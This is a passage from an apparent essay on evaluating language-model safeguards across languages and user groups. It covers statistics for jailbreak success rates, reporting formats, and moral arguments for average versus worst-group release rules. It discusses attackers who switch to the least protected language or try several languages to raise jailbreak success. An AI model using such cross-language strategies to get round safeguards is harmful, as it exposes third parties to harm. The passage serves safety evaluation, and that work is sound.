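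Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that every summary of group differences they examined, including the gap and the variance across groups, overstated the true differences. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A model can therefore look less equally robust across 40 languages than across 15 age bands merely because there are more languages.

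If the release rule uses the highest measured jailbreak rate, developers have an incentive to test fewer languages. A developer who tests 20 languages will tend to report a worse result than one who tests five, even if the two models are equally safe. Unequal testing also distorts the ranking, because a language with 50 attempts is more likely than one with 800 to come out worst or best by chance. Low-resource languages often get the fewest attempts because translators and human judges are hard to find.

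### Why the usual error bars fail

Testers often compute a confidence interval for a result by bootstrapping. They draw cases at random from each language's results, putting the case back each time, until they have a new sample as large as the original. They then compute the gap in the new sample, repeat both steps thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

Resampling works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. The gap cannot be negative, so when the true gap is zero, practically every resample gives a value above it. Resampling also adds chance variation to results that already contain some. With ten equally safe languages and 100 attempts in each, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the resampled rates have a standard deviation of about 4.2. The gap is therefore about 13 points in a typical resample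 and about 9 in the original data, although the true gap is zero.

In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the 95% bootstrap interval never included the true gap when that gap was zero, and included it in only 64% to 76% of runs when it was 10 points, instead of the intended 95%.

Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance across groups instead, because its bias has a simple formula. On average,

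$$\text{measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

so testers can estimate the last term and subtract it. Bootstrapped intervals need a second correction for the noise that resampling adds. In simulations with 100 groups, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance in at most 15% of runs, and intervals with both corrections contained it in 93% or more. The corrections can also change a conclusion. For a model that predicts incomes, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age in how many high earners the model identified. The corrected intervals included zero.

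The variance summarizes all the groups, however, and a release rule based on the worst group needs to know about one of them.

### Shuffling the results

Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which measures how large a gap chance alone would produce. The tester pools the outcomes from all the languages, randomly reassigns them so that each language has as many as before, and computes the gap. The tester repeats this several thousand times.

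If the safeguards work equally well in every language, the expected gap is the average over all the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. For example, if the real gap is 14 points, the shuffled gaps average 9 points and 2% of them reach 14, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test does not give an interval for the true gap, and a high p-value does not prove that the safeguards work equally well in every language.

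In their simulations, if the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse. Detecting one that is 5 points worse takes about 800 per language, since halving the difference requires roughly four times as many cases. These per-language numbers are nearly the same for five, ten or 20 languages. Each kind of attack needs its own cases, so detecting a 5-point difference among ten languages under each of four kinds of attack takes about 32,000 attempts.

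Many of the tests described above are smaller. If a test has 50 cases in each of five languages, about as many as Marx and Dunaiski used, and the true rate is 10% in every language, chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 10 points between the highest and lowest measured rates.

Showing that a group meets a robustness floor takes a different number of attempts than identifying the worst group. Suppose a group's attack success rate must be below 10%, and the developer wants the whole 95% interval to lie under that limit. A language with a true rate of 5% needs about 240 attempts to have an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 8% needs about 1,700. For a limit of 1%, even if no attack succeeds, it takes 299 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

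A measured rate without an interval is especially unhelpful near the limit. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *HiBayES* that few people would call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. They argue for decision rules based on probabilities, such as how likely it is that the true rate exceeds the limit.

### Attempts that are not independent

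These sample sizes assume that every case provides separate evidence. Test writers often produce many cases from one template, changing only a name or a phrase, and a model that mishandles one of them will probably mishandle the others. When Sabadin and colleagues applied their method to content filters, one set of about 140 cases per language came from only about 20 templates. The gap expected by chance was 1.7 times as large as with independent cases, so the 140 cases provided less evidence than 50 independent ones would have. When cases share templates, the tester should shuffle whole templates instead of single cases.

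Repeating each request has a similar limit. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure needs a wider interval because a different selection of questions would have given a different result. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the test's questions but not on the wider population.

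Attackers write their own requests, so a release decision usually depends on the wider population of possible requests. Ten attempts at each of 50 requests measure those 50 well, but they provide much less information about other requests than one attempt at each of 500 would.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to check whether a test has enough items for the comparison they want to make. Its guidance does not cover safeguard testing, so a developer cannot take a sample size for jailbreak tests from it.

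### What 450 answers can show

Madhava Gaikwad's test of Llama 3.1 8B in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* is an example of a small test. It used 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into five other languages. A small safety model labeled all 450 answers.

A common formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the measured rate. With no unsafe answers in English, that standard error is zero, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%, as if 75 answers had proved the model perfectly safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals of this type are usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval, which Gaikwad used for smaller subsets of the requests, works better:

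$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the measured rate, $n$ is the number of answers, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. The formula gives the following results for each language's 75 answers.

| Language | Unsafe answers | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9–14.7% |
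| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6–18.0% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6–18.0% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5–19.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5–19.7% |

A release committee could conclude that the model was safer in English on these requests. If the 35 unsafe answers had fallen at random among the 450, the chance that none would be in English is 0.13%, which is the p-value Gaikwad reports. This calculation treats the answers as independent, although each request appears six times. Shuffling the six answers to each request among the languages accounts for this and gives a p-value of at most 0.17%, however the unsafe answers are spread over the requests. The result is less certain to extend to other requests, because the 35 unsafe answers could come from as few as ten of the 75 requests.

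The committee could not say which language is worst. Swahili and Bengali each have three more unsafe answers than Tagalog, a gap of 4 percentage points. If five languages were equally safe and each had 75 independent answers, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would average nearly 8 points. The observed rates are closer together than chance would usually produce, perhaps because the requests are the same in each language.

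Comparing only the best and worst languages would have missed even the difference between English and the rest. If the answers were independent, about one shuffle in five would produce a gap as large as the one between English and Swahili. Comparing English with all the other languages is more sensitive because it uses every answer, and this was the comparison planned for the study. A committee that suspects a particular difference should specify it in advance and test for it directly.

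The Yoruba result is less certain than its interval suggests. Six of its seven unsafe answers came from 25 requests that include some background text, and no Yoruba speaker has checked the labels. If all six labels were wrong, the Yoruba rate would be 1 in 75, or 1.3%, and Yoruba would look safer than Tagalog. The labeling model may also have missed unsafe answers, so the correct count could be higher or lower than seven. It would be cheap to have a Yoruba speaker read all 75 answers, and the committee would learn more from that than from another statistical test.

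If the limit were 10%, English would pass and the other five languages would be undecided, because their intervals all contain 10%. The intervals do not account for labeling errors, so even the English result depends on the labeling model's accuracy.

### Groups that nobody listed

All of these calculations start from a list of groups, and a model can have the same attack success rate for every listed group but a higher rate for a combination of them. Suppose the rate is 2% for adults writing in English and teenagers writing in Urdu, but 18% for teenagers writing in English and adults writing in Urdu (invented rates, with groups of equal size). The rate is then 10% for each language and each age group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) named this problem and proved that searching all such combinations is computationally hard in the worst case, though common shortcuts can work in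 practice.

The number of attempts needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten languages, 16 targeted groups and three age bands make 480 combinations, which would take 96,000 attempts at 200 each. Even if the true jailbreak rate were 10% in every combination, the highest measured rate would be around 17% by chance.

In real data, groups shrink even faster as attributes are combined. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 5,000 patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators often drop such small groups or merge them into "other", which can hide the people a model serves worst. The software toolbox *meval*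 (2025) lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. These limits keep the analysis manageable, but they also exclude the smallest groups.

### Borrowing evidence from other groups

An evaluator can keep a small group in the analysis by combining its results with those of other groups. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from two simple estimates. Using only the group's own results is right on average but very noisy for a small group. Giving every group the overall rate is much less noisy but ignores any real difference. A compromise, called shrinkage, is a weighted average of the two. In its simplest form,

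$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{group's rate} + (1-w) \times \text{overall rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true rates typically differ between groups, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome and $n$ is the number of attempts in the group. As $n$ grows, $w$ approaches 1 and the group's own results dominate.

Suppose the overall jailbreak success rate is 5%, the groups' true rates typically differ from it by 5 points, and 4 out of 20 attempts succeed in one group. The group's observed rate of 20% gets a weight of about 0.51 and the overall rate gets the rest, so the estimate for the group is 12.7%. If 40 out of 200 attempts had succeeded, the weight would be 0.91 and the estimate 18.7%.

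The same idea works for combinations of groups, so the estimate for teenagers who write in Hindi can draw on results for other teenagers and other people who write in Hindi. Herlihy and colleagues found such estimates considerably more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially when groups were small. *SureMap* reports that companies using the same model can also improve their estimates by sharing only each group's average and number of cases, and that adding even one other company's data helped. Luettgau and colleagues recommend a related method for tests with fewer than 20 cases per group.

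Shrinkage is especially risky under a worst-group standard because it pulls a small group's estimate toward the average even if the group really is much worse. In the biography test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, for example, Claude Opus's accuracy for an Iranian with little education fell from 95.6% to 69.3%. It would have fallen only to about 91% if the effects of nationality and education had added up. An evaluator with few cases from that combination, relying mostly on the other groups, would have missed most of the drop. Shrunken estimates should therefore appear next to the group's own results, and a large difference between the two is a reason to collect more data.

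### The worst average over any share of users

Li and colleagues compute their worst-case average, which needs no list of groups, from a set of attributes $Z$, such as language, age and topic, and a minimum share $\alpha$ of users. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the attack success rate for users with attributes $Z$. The worst average over any part of the population with a share of at least $\alpha$ is

$$W_\alpha = \max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\mu(Z)] = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,\ 0)\big]\right\}$$

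where $Q$ stands for any such part. The first expression would require a search through every possible part. The second needs only one number, $\eta$, and the best choice is the rate that separates the worst-served share $\alpha$ from everyone else. The formula then gives the average rate within that share.

For model X in the invented example, group C makes up 1% of use and has a rate of 30%, while group B makes up 9% and has a rate of 3%. With $\alpha$ = 5%, the worst-served share consists of all of C and part of B, so $\eta$ is B's rate, 3%. C's rate exceeds $\eta$ by 27 points, so the result is 3% + (1/0.05) × 0.01 × 27%, or 8.4%. For model Y the result is 4.2%.

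In a real test, the evaluator sees only whether each attack succeeded, not $\mu(Z)$. Selecting the worst 5% of attempts by outcome would give a success rate of 100% even if only 5% of all attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues therefore train a statistical model on half the data to predict failures from the attributes, then average the highest predicted rates in the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results.

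They tried this on models that classify land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2013. One model had the lowest average loss, 2.44, but another with an average loss of 2.78 did better in the worst-served parts of the data. On images from 2016 to 2018, the second model had the lower loss both overall (2.84 against 2.94) and in Africa (3.08 against 4.46). Here, the worst-case measure predicted later performance better than the average did.

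The evaluator still has to choose the attributes in $Z$. If they do not include dialect or anything related to it, the method cannot find a dialect in which the safeguards fail. Li and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ from the size of a known small group, which was 5% in their warfarin dosing data. They show that the possible error grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so the guarantee for the worst 1% of users is 20 times looser than for the worst 20%. In jailbreak testing, the shares refer to whatever mix of attempts the testers made, so the testers have to weight the attempts to match real use before they can make claims about shares of users.

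### Where one group ends and another begins

A merged group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Merging groups can therefore lower the true worst-group rate but never raise it. For example, merging the six languages that native speakers labeled for Akinode and colleagues into one "African languages" group would give a rate of 32.7%. That group would pass a limit of 40%, which both Hausa and Chichewa fail.

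Splitting can mislead too, because it leaves fewer attempts in each group. A tester who randomly divided 1,000 English attempts into ten "dialects" would find a jailbreak rate near 15% in the worst one, even if the true rate was 10% in all of them. A critic can therefore make a model fail by splitting the groups further, and a developer can make it pass by merging them.

The simplest protection is to define the groups before anyone sees the results. It makes sense to separate two groups when there is reason to expect different robustness or harm and testers can collect enough attempts in each. If an unexpected group turns up later, testers should estimate its rate using only fresh attempts. For the random dialects, the fresh rate would average 10%, because the worst dialect looked worst only by chance.

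### A reporting format

Sabadin and colleagues recommend publishing every group's rate with its interval and number of cases, the measured gap, and the gap expected by chance. A release committee needs somewhat more, and the following would fit on one or two pages:

- **Groups:** how the developer defined them, when it fixed the list, and which groups it merged, added or left out.
- **Results for each group:** the number of attempts, the number of different requests, the attack success rate with its Wilson interval, and the share of labels that a speaker of the language checked.
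- **Average rate:** the figure with its interval and the weights behind it.
- **Gap:** the measured gap, the average gap after shuffling, and the p-value.
- **Possible worst groups:** every group that could plausibly have the highest true rate. The software package *csranks* (2024) can calculate such a set, and *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) also recommends reporting sets of possible ranks instead of exact ones.
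- **Retest:** the rate of the apparent worst group in fresh attempts.
- **Unlisted groups:** the worst average over any 20%, 5% and 1% of users, with the attributes used to calculate it.
- **Verdict for each group:** pass if the whole interval is below the limit, fail if it is all above, and otherwise undecided, with an estimate of how many more attempts would probably settle it.

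## Should a release decision follow the average or the worst group?

In the invented example with three language groups, model X has the lower average attack success rate (2.37% against 4.01%) and model Y has the lower worst-group rate (5% against 30%). More testing would not settle which one to release, because we assume all the rates are known. People who choose differently disagree about how to weigh harms to different people, or about how attackers will behave.

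### The argument for the average

Suppose a successful attack does equally serious harm in every group, it makes sense to add up harms to different people, and attackers are spread across the groups in the same proportions as ordinary users. Then the model with the lowest average rate does the least total harm. For each successful attack that choosing Y prevents in group C, it allows between seven and eight more in groups A and B.

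The economist John Harsanyi argued that adding up is also the impartial thing to do. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he describes someone choosing between two societies who is equally likely to be any person in the one they choose. A rational chooser would pick the society with the higher average utility, where utility measures how well a person's life goes by their own preferences. In the example, someone equally likely to be any of the people attacked has a 2.37% chance of harm under X and a 4.01% chance under Y, so they would choose X. This gives everyone's interests the same weight, including those of people in group C.

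Judging a model by its worst group is a form of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Harsanyi objected that this makes a decision depend entirely on the worst possibility, however unlikely. Someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull job, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Harsanyi's moral examples are harder to dismiss. In one of them, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug because they are worse off, even though it would restore the other patient to normal health.

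Suppose the developer can retrain model Y so that its attack success rate is 4.9% in every group. The worst-group rate falls from 5% to 4.9%, so a developer following a strict worst-group rule would choose the retrained version. In 100,000 attempts, however, retraining prevents one successful attack in group C and adds 810 in group A and 81 in group B.

The rule also lets the result for any one group block a release, however small the group is and however poorly testers have measured its rate. If testers made only 50 attempts in group C, Y's measured rate there would be 10% or higher about one time in ten, even though the true rate is 5%. A developer with a limit of 10% would then withhold the model from everyone because of chance variation in a few answers.

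Harsanyi was criticizing John Rawls, whose difference principle applies maximin to justice. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a principle of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and that the reasons for one do not depend on the other. If Rawls is right, the job example is not an objection to the difference principle, because it concerns one person's gamble, but the antibiotic example still is, because it involves two people with competing claims.

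In a postscript, Harsanyi quotes Rawls's reply to the antibiotic example, that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". It applies to a society's institutions, not to a doctor's choice of which patient to treat. Harsanyi found this inept, since a country that divides medical resources among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice as the doctor. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) attributes the disagreement to different moral ideals rather than a mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi's model expresses impersonality, while Rawls's expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. So a developer cannot expect a better theory of rational choice to decide between X and Y.

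Harsanyi granted that maximin can be a useful approximation, for example in studies of taxation, because it requires less detailed comparison of how much different people gain. It has a similar advantage here, because a developer can calculate the worst-group rate without knowing each group's share of use. Calculating the average requires those shares, and the figures may be out of date.

The argument for the average assumes that every successful attack does the same harm, and this is its most doubtful assumption. If people in group C have no hospital nearby, dangerous advice about drugs will kill more of them. Once a successful attack in group C does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as one elsewhere, Y does less total harm. Someone who adds up harms should then choose Y, so an average that ignores severity is a poor guide even by Harsanyi's standard.

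### The complaint of the least protected group

An average can stay low while a small group has almost no protection. Even if every attack in group C succeeded, X's average would rise only to 3.07%, still lower than Y's. A developer who aims only to lower the average also has little reason to help group C, because cutting A's rate by one point lowers the average as much as cutting C's by 90 points.

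Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the principles of their society as equals, without knowing their wealth, talents or position. Each wants to protect their interests, so no one has a reason to accept a lasting loss because others would gain more. Rawls concludes that they would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular. Model X does not meet that condition because people in group C get nothing in return for group A's better protection, and another available model would cut group C's rate from 30% to 5%.

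But Rawls's principles apply primarily to the basic structure of society, the institutions that assign rights and duties and distribute wealth and authority. A company's choice between two models is a much smaller matter, and any loss it imposes may not last, since a new model could replace the chosen one within months. The argument is stronger against a general practice of following the average, because if every large developer did so at every release, speakers of small languages could be the worst off each time.

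The people a model protects worst may also not be the least advantaged in Rawls's sense. If group C consists of well-paid bankers who write in a language with few speakers, Rawls's principle gives no reason to favor them over poor people in group A. A developer who appeals to Rawls therefore has to know more about a group than its attack success rate.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory applies more directly to single decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections do not add up to outweigh a large one.

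Suppose each person in the example is the target of one attack. Choosing X over Y raises the risk to each person in group C by 25 points, while choosing Y over X raises it by 2 points for each person in group A and 1 point for each person in B. The people in C have by far the strongest individual objection, so Scanlon's approach favors Y, no matter how many people are in A.

That comparison uses the risks people face before anyone knows who will be hurt. Comparing the harms after the attacks gives the opposite answer. If every successful attack does the same harm, each victim of either model has an equally strong objection, and Scanlon's followers can break the tie by counting victims. X has 2,370 victims per 100,000 people and Y has 4,010, so the tie-break favors X. Scanlon originally compared objections in retrospect, but he and most of his followers now prefer to judge risks in advance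 or to combine the two perspectives.

Judging risks in advance also causes problems. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an unexploded mine will seriously injure one of 100 people working in a field. Another person could disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each worker faces only a 1% risk, so the person who could disarm the mine has the strongest objection and may refuse. That seems wrong, because someone will certainly suffer the much greater harm. People in group A are like the workers, because Y adds a small risk for each of them and many of them will be hurt.

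The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to the view that claims should never be added up. In one of his cases, everyone will die at 30 unless someone intervenes. One option would let a woman, Blue, live to 70, and the other would let her and a million others live to 35. Comparing claims one at a time favors giving Blue 40 more years, a conclusion Parfit considered clearly false. Such comparisons would also favor Y if group A were a thousand times larger, even though each success prevented in C would then mean more than 7,000 additional successes in A.

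The objections of people in group C are a good reason to give their protection extra weight, but a much weaker reason to put it ahead of everyone else's however much protection others lose. These objections count only if people in group C suffer the harm. In the earlier example of ransomware requested in Lao and used on a hospital, the patients suffer it, so the objection is theirs.

### Attackers who switch to the weakest language

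In cases like the hospital attack, there is an argument for the worst-group rate that has nothing to do with fairness. It depends on these assumptions:

- The harm falls on third parties, so an attacker can cause it from any group.
- Attackers can move to the weakest group cheaply, for example by using translation software.
- They know which group is weakest or can find out by trying.
- The harmful answer is still useful after they translate it back.

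If these hold, the languages of ordinary users no longer predict the languages of attacks. Suppose a share $s$ of attackers switches to group C and the rest stay spread out as before. The overall attack success rates are then

$$\text{X: } 2.37\%\,(1-s) + 30\%\,s \qquad\qquad \text{Y: } 4.01\%\,(1-s) + 5\%\,s$$

X has an advantage of 1.64 points among attackers who stay, and Y has an advantage of 25 points among those who switch. The two models are therefore equal when

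$$s = \frac{1.64}{1.64 + 25} \approx 6.2\%$$

If more than about 6% of attackers switch, Y has the lower overall rate. At 10%, the rates are 5.1% for X and 4.1% for Y, and if everyone switches, they are 30% and 5%. Someone who cares only about total harm should therefore choose Y above the 6% threshold and X below it.

The worst-group rate can also understate the risk. An attacker who tries a request in all three languages succeeds at least as often as in the language where the model is weakest, and at most as often as the sum of the three rates. That gives 30% to 35% for X and 5% to 13% for Y. The difference grows with the number of languages. If a model had a rate of 5% in each of 40 languages and the results were independent, an attacker who tried them all would succeed 87% of the time. In the 2023 test, trying several languages raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 53% to 79%. For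 harm to third parties, testers should therefore also measure how often an attack succeeds when the attacker can try several languages.

Bad translation weakens the argument but doesn't necessarily defeat it. If half of the successful answers in group C became useless in translation, about 12% of attackers would have to switch before Y did better.

Attackers may also have an easier option than changing languages. If a jailbreak in English worked 60% of the time against both models, an attacker who knew it would have no reason to write in Lao, and the choice between X and Y would matter only for attackers who did not know it. But jailbreaks can work better in other languages, as one did against Claude Sonnet 4. The relevant weak point is therefore the most effective combination of language and attack that someone can find.

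The argument mostly fails when the person who asks is the one who gets hurt. A teenager who asks in English about extreme dieting will not switch to Swahili in search of worse advice. Such users stay in their groups, so the average over ordinary use still measures how many of them get harmful answers. (A bilingual person who is determined to get information about self-harm might switch, and would then be both attacker and victim.)

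The argument that attackers can switch to the weakest group also fails when the groups are targets of abuse. Someone who wants hateful text about Muslims gains little from a model that readily produces it about disabled people, though they can still make the request in another language. Switching is easiest between groups defined by what users say about themselves.

### Rules between the average and the worst group

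A developer can give badly protected people more weight than an average does while still counting everyone else. The philosophical basis is the Priority View in Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike maximin, it allows large enough benefits to better-off people to outweigh benefits to the worst off. Parfit leaves the size of the extra weight to judgment.

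In the example, Y is better if each success in group C counts more than about 7.6 times as much as one elsewhere, and X is better if it counts less. A release committee may find this threshold useful because its members can discuss whether protecting someone in group C is really seven or eight times as important as protecting someone in another group. As with Rawls, the answer should depend on how well off the people in C are in general.

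Instead of weighting particular groups, a developer can penalize high rates by raising each one to a power before averaging:

$$\sum_g p_g\, r_g^{\,k}$$

Here $p_g$ is a group's share of use and $r_g$ is its attack success rate. When $k = 1$, the formula gives the average rate. As $k$ grows, the highest rate increasingly determines which model does better. Squaring the rates still favors X, but cubing them favors Y, with the switch at an exponent slightly above 2.1. The formula treats every group in the same way, but few people have a considered opinion about whether the exponent should be 2 or 3.

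A committee could also set a floor, or minimum defense rate, for every group and choose the passing model with the best average. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes such floors, called minimum rate constraints, for systems that make decisions about people. In the example, the committee would choose Y with any floor above 70% and up to 95%, so its members could agree on the model without agreeing on the exact floor. Neither model passes a floor above 95%.

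A floor can still produce something like Harsanyi's examples when models are close to it. Suppose a model must block at least 90% of attacks in every group. One model has an attack success rate of 2% in groups A and B and 11% in group C, so it fails. Another has 9% in groups A and B and 9.9% in group C, so it passes. If group C accounts for 1% of attempts, choosing the passing model prevents 11 successful attacks in group C per 100,000 total attempts and adds 6,930 in the other groups. A sensible developer would try to repair the model that narrowly failed before releasing the other one.

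A developer who does not want to name groups or set a floor can use the average over a chosen share of the worst-served users. Y does better on this measure for the worst-served 10%, but X does better for any share above 18%. The measure leaves out everyone outside the chosen share, so X's attack success rate in group A could rise from 2% to 3%, adding 900 successful attacks per 100,000 attempts, without changing X's result for the worst-served 10%. Using the overall average as well is safer.

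The table applies each rule to the choice between X and Y, and to the choice between Y and the retrained version with a rate of 4.9% in every group.

| Rule | X or Y? | Y or retrained Y? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average rate | X | Y |
| Lowest worst-group rate | Y | Retrained Y |
| Successes in group C count ten times | Y | Y |
| Lowest average of squared rates | X | Y |
| Floor of 90% defense, then lowest average | Y | Y |
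| Lowest average over the worst-served 10% | Y | Y |

All the intermediate rules reject the retrained version, which protects group C a tenth of a point better but nearly everyone else worse. Most of them also favor Y over X at the settings shown, but a developer who wanted to release X could find a setting that allowed it, so the developer should choose the weight, floor or share before seeing the results.

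### Levelling down

Unlike these rules, a rule that minimizes the gap between groups rewards a developer for making a well-protected group less safe, which philosophers call levelling down. X's gap would fall from 28 points to zero if attacks succeeded 30% of the time in every group, but nobody in group C would be any safer.

Parfit turned levelling down into an objection to the belief that inequality is bad in itself. If it is, removing an inequality must be an improvement in at least one way, even when some people lose and nobody gains. For example, it would be better in one way if the sighted became blind. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts this but adds that equality is not all that matters, so nobody should blind anyone. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. Parfit (2012) replies that it is not enough to call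 levelling down worse overall, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

A release committee can leave that dispute open, since neither philosopher would want it to release the levelled-down model. The practical danger is that a developer levels down by accident. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can help Black patients by marking more of the uncertain cases as high risk, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by marking fewer white patients as high risk, but that only causes the system to miss more cancers.

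Software can make results worse for the better-served group without anyone intending it. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, so a program that has to equalize results between two groups while staying as accurate as possible tends to raise one group's results and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, and both reduced the gap partly by making results worse for the better-served group, which readers can't see in a report that gives only the gap.

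The researchers then replaced the demand for equality with a floor. On a standard dataset where the original system made favorable decisions less often for women than for men, a high enough floor raised the women's rate to the men's without lowering the men's, but overall accuracy fell. A floor for jailbreak defense may have a similar drawback, because a model that blocks more attacks in a language may also refuse more harmless requests.

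Choosing Y over X could itself be levelling down, since attacks in group A succeed twice as often with Y. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept a loss for one group only if it is necessary for another group's gain. If the developer could reduce C's rate to 5% while leaving A's at 2% and B's at 3%, releasing Y would unnecessarily expose people in A and B to additional successful attacks. So before accepting Y, a committee should ask whether anyone has tried to build a model with those rates.

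Withholding a model from everyone because its robustness for one group falls below a floor can also be levelling down. If only people in group C would be hurt, and the developer could withhold the model from them alone, denying it to group A does not make anyone in C safer. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that the pressure levelling down creates might justify it. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing any marriage licenses until the courts settled whether the state's marriage law was valid, as a step toward letting same-sex couples marry. Jackson, Mississippi, by contrast, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them.

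Delaying a model's release could work like the Oregon decision if the best-protected group is also the developer's largest market, because the developer would have a commercial reason to fix the safeguards for the other groups. If the developer has no plan to fix them, the delay keeps the model from group A without helping group C.

### Benefits and alternatives

Harsanyi's principle concerns average utility, which includes what people gain from a model as well as the harm it does. Attack success rates measure only part of the harm. In the example of the two jobs, taking the flight makes sense only because the job in Chicago is so much better. A committee that compared only the risk of a crash would choose New York under either rule.

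The benefits of a release can also differ between groups. A model may be most useful to people who have few other sources of information in their language, or of little use to them if it often misunderstands that language. Harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks, so a small difference in over-refusal between groups can affect more people than the difference in attack success. A committee should look at both over-refusal and attack success for each group.

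Whether a release makes people less safe also depends on what they would use instead. Suppose 1,000 people in group C want dangerous advice about drugs, and the only alternative is an open model with an attack success rate of 40% (an invented figure). If the developer releases X, 300 of them get the advice. If the developer withholds X, 400 get it if everyone turns to the open model, and 200 if only half do. Releasing X therefore leads to less harm than withholding it only if more than three quarters would use the open model instead. For Y, the threshold is one eighth. A model with a bad worst-group rate can still be an improvement for that group, but the developer needs evidence about what people would do without it.

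The relevant measure of harm to third parties is how much the new model adds to what attackers can already get. The Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, added little. A release can't be defended on those grounds if the model can do what no available alternative can, and the most disputed releases are usually those of the most capable models.

Letting developers rely on this reasoning freely would be risky. Every developer can point to another company's weaker safeguards, and if all of them do, the least protected model on the market becomes the standard for the rest. Developers also profit from release, so they have a reason to overestimate its benefits.

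The people who benefit from a language model may not be the ones at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology and is killed by debris from a passing plane. People who have never used a language model can likewise lose their savings to a scam written with one. One possible justification is that everyone benefits from a society that leaves people free to pursue their own goals, even if some of what they do imposes small risks on others. This is reasonable when the risk is small for everyone, but much less convincing to people in group C if attacks on them succeed 15 times as often as attacks on people in group A.

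### Which rule suits which harm

The best rule depends mainly on who gets hurt and whether attackers can switch groups. It also depends on severity, because requiring a minimum level of robustness for every group is justified only where a failure does serious damage. Even when the victims all speak one language, as with fraud, an attacker can write the request in another, so testers should vary the language of the request separately from the language of the output.

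| Type of harm | Can attackers switch groups? | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm to third parties, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon | Yes, by translating the request | Highest success rate an attacker can reach in any language, including by trying several |
| Fraud against speakers of one language | They can change the language of the request, but not the language the victims read | A floor for each community of victims, tested with requests in several languages |
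| Hateful text about a group | They can change the language, but not the target | A floor for each target, then the lowest average weighted by the likely volume of abuse |
| Serious harm to the user who asks, such as advice on self-harm | Rarely | A floor for each group of users, then the lowest average weighted by severity, compared with what those users would otherwise use |
| Minor or easily reversible harm | Makes little difference | Lowest average, taking benefits and over-refusal into account |

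## What do developers and governments check before release?

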